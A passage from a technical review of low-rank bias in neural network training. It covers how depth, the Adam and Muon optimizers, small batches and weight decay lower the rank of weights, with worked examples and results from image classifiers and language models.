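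On ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, replacing each linear layer in AlexNet with two raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 59.1%. The same change raised ResNet18's accuracy by only 0.4 points and reduced accuracy in ResNet34 and deeper networks.

In the CIFAR-100 network, the extra layers lowered the rank of both the features and the multiplied-out weights. But this may not be why accuracy improved, because the extra layers also change the speed and path of training. When Huh and colleagues instead added an explicit penalty on effective rank, accuracy stayed at 86.9% on CIFAR-10 and rose only to 57.2% on CIFAR-100. In the ResNet-20 tests in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, accuracy tended to be lower when effective rank was lower.

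### Rank during training

The rank of the weights can fall and then rise during a single run. In both the original CIFAR-100 network and the one with extra linear layers, Huh and colleagues found that the smaller singular values initially shrank relative to the largest one, then slowly recovered over the rest of the 180 epochs.

Huh and colleagues note that existing theory did not explain the later rise, possibly because the theory assumes balanced initial weights and infinitely small steps. A rise would be consistent with greedy low-rank learning, in which a few channels grow first and others follow. It fits less well with a steady approach to rank one, although 180 epochs of training are weak evidence about the theorem's limit.

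Whether a layer looks nearly rank-one also depends on how rank is measured. Huh and colleagues preferred effective rank to stable rank partly because stable rank was often close to 1 in their networks, even when the smaller singular values varied in informative ways. Their published comparison of the measures uses the end-to-end maps of linear networks, so it doesn't show that the layers of nonlinear networks have stable ranks near 1.

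In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tracked the singular values and singular vectors of weight matrices in a wider range of models, including convolutional image classifiers, image generators, recurrent networks for speech recognition and transformer language models such as the Pythia family. Yunis reports that effective rank commonly decreases across tasks and that the top singular vectors settle earlier in training than the others. Some of the decrease may come from weight decay, which *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks* describes as essential for a low-rank bias under stochastic gradient descent.

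In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) tracked the rank of features in 4,084 small networks, both linear and nonlinear. Each network had to learn a linear function with 64 inputs and 64 outputs from 32 examples. At selected epochs, Gowda and Mittal computed the stable rank of every layer's features and recorded the lowest. They then sorted the runs by how this minimum changed.

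| Lowest stable rank across layers | Share of runs | Share of these with final training loss below 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| above 1.5 throughout | 42.8% | 35.1% |
| at most 1.5 at some point, then recovers | 4.6% | 82.9% |
| falls to 1.5 or below without recovering | 25.6% | 41.0% |
| stays within 0.05 of 1 | 27.1% | 0.9% |

Almost none of the networks in the last row learned the task, so rank-one features usually indicated failed training rather than a simple solution. Most of these networks already had rank-one features at the first recorded epoch, so long training did not cause the collapse. The collapse was more common in deeper networks and rarer in those with skip connections, which fits the measurements of random networks by Huh and colleagues.

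Runs with the temporary collapse in the second row were rare but succeeded most often. Gowda and Mittal caution that this is only an association, because they used the final epoch to classify the runs. They also trained larger image classifiers on CIFAR-10, including a vision transformer. In those, the link between how the rank changed and whether training succeeded depended on the configuration.

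### Adam and Muon

Gradients often have low rank even in nonlinear networks. According to the literature review by Xu and colleagues, earlier theory shows that in two-layer networks with one output, the first layer's gradient is approximately rank-one for Gaussian inputs and approximately rank-two for more general data. Plain gradient descent takes steps proportional to the gradient, so each step has the same rank as the gradient. Adam and Muon transform the gradient first, so the step's rank can differ.

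Adam's first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries. Consider

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0.1&-0.01\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{sign}(G)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stable rank of $G$ is 1.0004, but the matrix of signs has a stable rank of 2. Muon, a newer optimizer designed for weight matrices, averages recent gradients, then makes the singular values of that average nearly equal while keeping its singular directions. Applied to $G$ alone, Muon would also give a step with a stable rank of about 2.

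However, neither transformation raises the rank of a gradient that has rank exactly one. The sign matrix of a rank-one matrix also has rank one, and Muon rescales only the single nonzero singular value. The difference therefore appears in the one-output linear networks of the 2018 theorem only when the optimizer combines gradients from several steps. Those gradients can point in different directions, so their average may have small additional singular values, which Muon then amplifies.

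This may be why the updates in Xu and colleagues' four-layer networks kept less closely to the predicted subspaces under Adam and Muon than under stochastic gradient descent with momentum, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Xu and colleagues also tested their low-rank subspaces in VGG-16, a larger image classifier with convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They gave the fully connected part a low-rank form with an internal width of 20 and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent, starting from convolutional layers already trained on ImageNet. With the predicted subspaces, the network's accuracy was very similar to that of the full-rank version, whereas with random subspaces of the same size it was never better than guessing.

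With the convolutional layers kept fixed, the low-rank version was 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate, and doubling the internal width noticeably narrowed the gap. These runs used weight decay, so the result shows that low-rank layers can be enough for the task, but not that gradient descent alone would produce them.

Theory suggests that Muon may favour weights of higher rank. Muon's step lowers the loss the most, to first order, among all steps with the same spectral norm, and extra channels no stronger than the top one don't increase that norm. But Xu and colleagues measured the updates, not the final rank of the weights, so their experiments don't test this prediction.

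Any such test would have to compare optimizers at the same training loss, because some can fit the data much better than others. In Gowda and Mittal's regression runs, the estimated odds of reaching a loss below 0.001 were about 175 times higher with Adam than with momentum, after adjusting for depth, architecture and how the rank changed during training.

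## How much of the low rank comes from weight decay?

Practitioners train most networks with weight decay, which adds the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2$ to the loss. Each step of gradient descent then multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ and subtracts $\eta$ times the gradient of the original loss. Low rank in such a network could come from this shrinkage, from the mechanism of the 2018 theorem, or both.

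### A penalty on factors is a penalty on rank

Weight decay does not lower the rank of an isolated matrix, because it shrinks all the singular values by the same factor. For example, multiplying a matrix with singular values 5 and 1 by 0.98 fifty times reduces them to 1.82 and 0.36, but its stable rank is still 1.04. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) contrasts this with a decay that subtracts the same amount from each singular value. Subtracting 0.02 fifty times would leave 4 and 0.

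Ordinary decay can lower rank when a network multiplies matrices together. Suppose $W=AB$ has singular values $\sigma_j$, with output directions $u_j$ and input directions $v_j$. Then

$$\sum_j\sigma_j=\sum_j(A^\top u_j)^\top(Bv_j)\le\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\|A^\top u_j\|^2+\|Bv_j\|^2\right)\le\tfrac12\left(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\right).$$

Both inequalities become equalities if $A$ and $B$ each carry every channel of $W$ with gain $\sqrt{\sigma_j}$ and nothing else. The smallest possible total squared norm of two factors whose product is $W$ is therefore twice the nuclear norm of $W$, provided the hidden layer has at least as many units as the rank of $W$.

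For $L$ factors the minimum is $L\sum_j\sigma_j^{2/L}$, the formula used earlier for networks with many classes. The proof combines two inequalities. A classical result on singular values, due to Horn, gives

$$\sum_j\sigma_j(W_L\cdots W_1)^{2/L}\le\sum_j\prod_{k=1}^L\sigma_j(W_k)^{2/L},$$

where each matrix's singular values are in decreasing order. Each product on the right is a geometric mean of the $L$ numbers $\sigma_j(W_k)^2$, so it is at most their average. Summing over $j$ gives $\tfrac1L\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2$.

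With two factors, the penalty may still prefer a matrix of higher rank. Suppose three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}?&1\\1&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Filling in ½ gives a rank-two matrix with singular values 1.5 and 0.5, while filling in 2 gives a rank-one matrix with singular value 2.5. The table shows the smallest total squared norm of the layers that can produce each matrix.

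| Layers | Missing entry ½ (rank 2) | Missing entry 2 (rank 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 5.82 | 5.53 |
| 4 | 7.73 | 6.32 |
| 10 | 19.55 | 12.01 |

The entry with the lowest penalty is ½ with two layers and 2 with three. A power such as $2/3$ penalizes small singular values relatively more, so one large singular value has a lower penalty than two moderate ones.

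### Decay during training

In *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024) studied the two-factor case for any differentiable loss. They proved that every local minimum of the loss with weight decay on $A$ and $B$ corresponds to a local minimum of the same loss with the nuclear-norm penalty $\lambda\|AB\|_*$ instead, where the hidden width limits the rank of $AB$. Under gradient flow, if the weights stay bounded, the difference between the two penalized losses shrinks exponentially, so training starts to penalize the nuclear norm long before it converges.

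They also solved a linear regression with whitened inputs. With weight decay $\lambda$, a two-layer network subtracts $\lambda$ from each singular value of the best-fitting map and sets those below $\lambda$ to zero, whereas a single layer divides them all by $1+\lambda$. For example, if the singular values are 2, 1 and 0.3 and $\lambda=0.5$, the two-layer network ends at 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and the single layer at 1.33, 0.67 and 0.2.

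For linear networks with one output, decay gives a stronger result than the 2018 theorem with a much shorter proof. At a stationary point the pull of the loss exactly balances the decay:

$$\lambda W_k=-\frac{\partial\mathcal R}{\partial W_k}.$$

The gradient on the right always has rank at most one, so $W_k$ does too. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025) use this argument for the logistic loss in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*. The argument shows that the weights themselves have rank one, not just their rescaled limit, and it doesn't need separable data or weights that grow without limit.

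Take again the two-layer example in which $W_1$ starts as the identity. Without decay, its weaker singular value stays at 1 forever. With $\lambda=0.01$ it is $e^{-0.01t}$, because the data never pull on that channel. At time 200 the stable rank is 1.005 with decay and 1.16 without it. The stronger singular value settles at 1.87, where the loss is 0.007. If one in ten copies of each point has the wrong label, the stable rank stays at 1.47 without decay but still goes to 1 with it. (Decay above 0.71 would drive all the weights in this example to zero.)

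### Small batches and forgetting

With several outputs, the gradient over a whole data set can have high rank, but a single example's gradient for a fully connected layer still has rank at most one. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, based a theorem on this fact. Stochastic gradient descent with batches of $B$ examples adds a matrix of rank at most $B$ at each step, while decay shrinks everything from earlier steps. Over $n$ steps,

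$$W(T)=(1-2\eta\lambda)^n\,W(T-n)+(\text{a matrix of rank at most }nB),$$

where the 2 appears because their penalty has no factor of ½. If the layer's norm settles down, the rescaled layer eventually comes within $\epsilon$ of a matrix whose rank is at most

$$\frac{B\ln(2/\epsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

For convolutional layers, the bound is multiplied by the number of patches the filter is applied to. The theorem makes no assumptions about the data and covers many architectures, but the bound is loose. Galanti and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 units per layer on CIFAR-10 using batches of 6, a step size of 0.1 and $\lambda=0.008$. For $\epsilon=0.3$, these settings give a bound of about 7,100. With the more usual batches of 128 and $\lambda=0.0005$, the bound is about 2.4 million, which is too large to restrict the rank.

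Their experiments show the trends the bound suggests. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, changing one setting at a time, and counted the singular values larger than a thousandth of the largest. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average count. Without weight decay, the batch size made very little difference. They saw the same pattern in several other architectures, including a small vision transformer.

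Batch size also changes how much weight decay shrinks the starting weights, because smaller batches mean more steps in a fixed number of epochs. With the step-size schedule used in the comparison, which starts at 0.1, and $\lambda=0.0005$, decay alone would reduce the starting weights to about 8% of their original size with batches of 128, and to less than $10^{-17}$ of it with batches of 8. Random starting weights usually have full rank, so some of the batch-size effect may come from how much decay shrinks them rather than from the low rank of each batch's gradient.

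*Towards Better Generalization* (2024) gives a sharper result for two-layer ReLU networks trained with the squared loss, small batches and weight decay. The weight matrix ends up close to a rank-two matrix if training continues until the gradient on each batch is small.

### Nonlinear networks at a stationary point

The balance between decay and gradient also holds in nonlinear networks, but the gradient can have a rank as high as the number of examples. Zangrando, Deidda and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias*, showed that this rank falls when examples cluster by class. If all examples with the same label have identical features at some layer, they also have identical gradients for every later layer. With $K$ classes, the gradient for each of those layers has rank at most $K$, and so do the layer's weights.

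For features that only roughly cluster, they proved that each layer's distance from the nearest matrix of rank at most $K$ is at most

$$\frac{M}{\lambda}\,V,$$

where $V$ is the variance within clusters at an earlier layer and $M$ depends on the second derivatives of the gradient. Since $M$ depends on the trained weights, which themselves depend on $\lambda$, the formula doesn't show directly how rank changes with decay.

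They tested the prediction with four-layer networks on artificial data with ten Gaussian clusters. For every decay strength they tried, the layers had essentially rank ten once the clusters were narrow enough. This differs from the rank-one layers of the 2018 theorem because the rank reflects the number of classes.

Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori proved a bound that doesn't depend on clustering, for homogeneous networks with one output and $L$ layers. At a non-zero stationary point with the logistic loss, the average alignment ratio is at least

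$$(\lambda e)^{1-1/L}\,e^{-1/L}.$$

This lower bound increases with decay but is tiny at practical strengths. For three layers and $\lambda=10^{-4}$ it is 0.003, which is uninformative for a 100 × 100 matrix because its ratio is always at least 0.1. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also trained small ReLU networks on 1,000 random inputs for 5,000 epochs, and the average alignment ratio rose with $\lambda$ even when the networks misclassified many examples. Networks trained with decay can therefore have low rank even when they fit the data poorly, whereas the limit in the 2018 theorem requires the loss to go to zero.

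They also trained pairs of networks on two tasks with perpendicular inputs and added their weights together. With enough weight decay, the combined network performed nearly as well on each task as the network trained for it. With too little, it did much worse, because what remained of each network's initial weights interfered with the other's task. Their usual setting of $10^5$ steps of size 1 with $\lambda=10^{-4}$ shrinks that remainder to about $e^{-10}$ of its original size.

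### Attention layers and language models

Attention layers are a good place to test for the two-factor effect because they contain two direct matrix products, query–key and value–output. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters and varied the weight decay only in the attention layers. They measured rank as the fraction of singular values needed to reach 95% of their sum. The rank of both products fell as decay increased, and the common setting of 0.1 gave noticeably lower ranks than no decay.

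Weight decay in the attention layers had a small effect on the models' predictions. With decay of 0.1 in the other layers, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 11.72 without decay in the attention layers, 11.67 with decay of 0.1 and 11.70 with 0.25. The standard errors were 0.02 to 0.03.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found a weaker effect in larger models. They trained versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, changing only the weight decay, from 0 to 1.0. By the same measure, the query–key and value–output products were both still nearly full-rank at the default decay of 0.1. A decay of 1.0 roughly halved the rank of the query–key product but left the value–output product close to full rank. In smaller Llama-2 models, the rank of the value–output product was stable up to a decay of 1.0.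 Above that, both the rank and the models' performance collapsed.

Part of the reason may be that these runs were short. Given the batch size and learning rates that Han and colleagues list, decay of 0.1 would by itself shrink the starting weights by only about 27%, compared with 96% for decay of 1.0. But the released OLMo-2 model, trained for far longer, is also nearly full-rank. Runs with seven times as much data had lower ranks with decay of 0.1, but Han and colleagues tentatively attribute this to a different learning-rate schedule.

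"Full rank" here means a rank of 128. Each attention head's query–key product is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix, but its rank can't exceed 128 because the head has only 128 dimensions. Some low rank in transformers is therefore due to the architecture rather than training.

Comparing ordinary weight decay with the decay that subtracts from singular values gives an idea of how much rank ordinary decay leaves in place. In a 257-million-parameter language model, Andriianov and colleagues found that subtracting from the singular values lowered the average effective rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay, while the validation loss rose by 1.1%. They then compressed 500-million-parameter models by replacing their matrices with low-rank ones, allowing the loss to rise by 4%. Models trained with the singular-value subtraction shrank by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14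 for those trained with ordinary decay.

### Telling the two causes apart

The final weights may not show whether their low rank came from weight decay or from the bias of gradient descent. In the two-layer example, training with any decay below 0.71 ends with aligned, rank-one layers and an end-to-end vector in the maximum-margin direction. The 2018 theorem gives the same structure for the rescaled weights without decay.

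The smaller singular values are more useful for telling the two effects apart. The 2018 mechanism can leave them at their original size, whereas weight decay shrinks toward zero any that the data don't maintain. A measure of rank can therefore detect one effect and miss the other. The earlier example, a random 4096 × 4096 matrix with one strong added channel, has a stable rank of 2, but about 96% of its singular values exceed a thousandth of the largest. Galanti and colleagues would count almost all of these toward the rank, so their runs without weight decay don't rule out a single dominant channel.

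Other evidence points to weight decay. Yunis studied grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to predict new data well only much later. The weight matrices became low-rank at the same time as the predictions improved, and neither change occurred without enough decay. In larger networks, Yunis found only weak alignment between neighbouring layers, mostly confined to the top singular vectors. This counts against directly applying either the 2018 proof or the linear theory of decay, since both predict aligned layers.

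*The Implicit Bias of Depth* found low-rank solutions in linear networks with many classes trained without any penalty, so weight decay is not the only possible cause. But low rank in a network trained with decay is not by itself evidence for the 2018 mechanism. Supporting that mechanism would require training the same network without decay to a similar training loss and showing that the top channel still dominates because it has grown relative to the starting weights.
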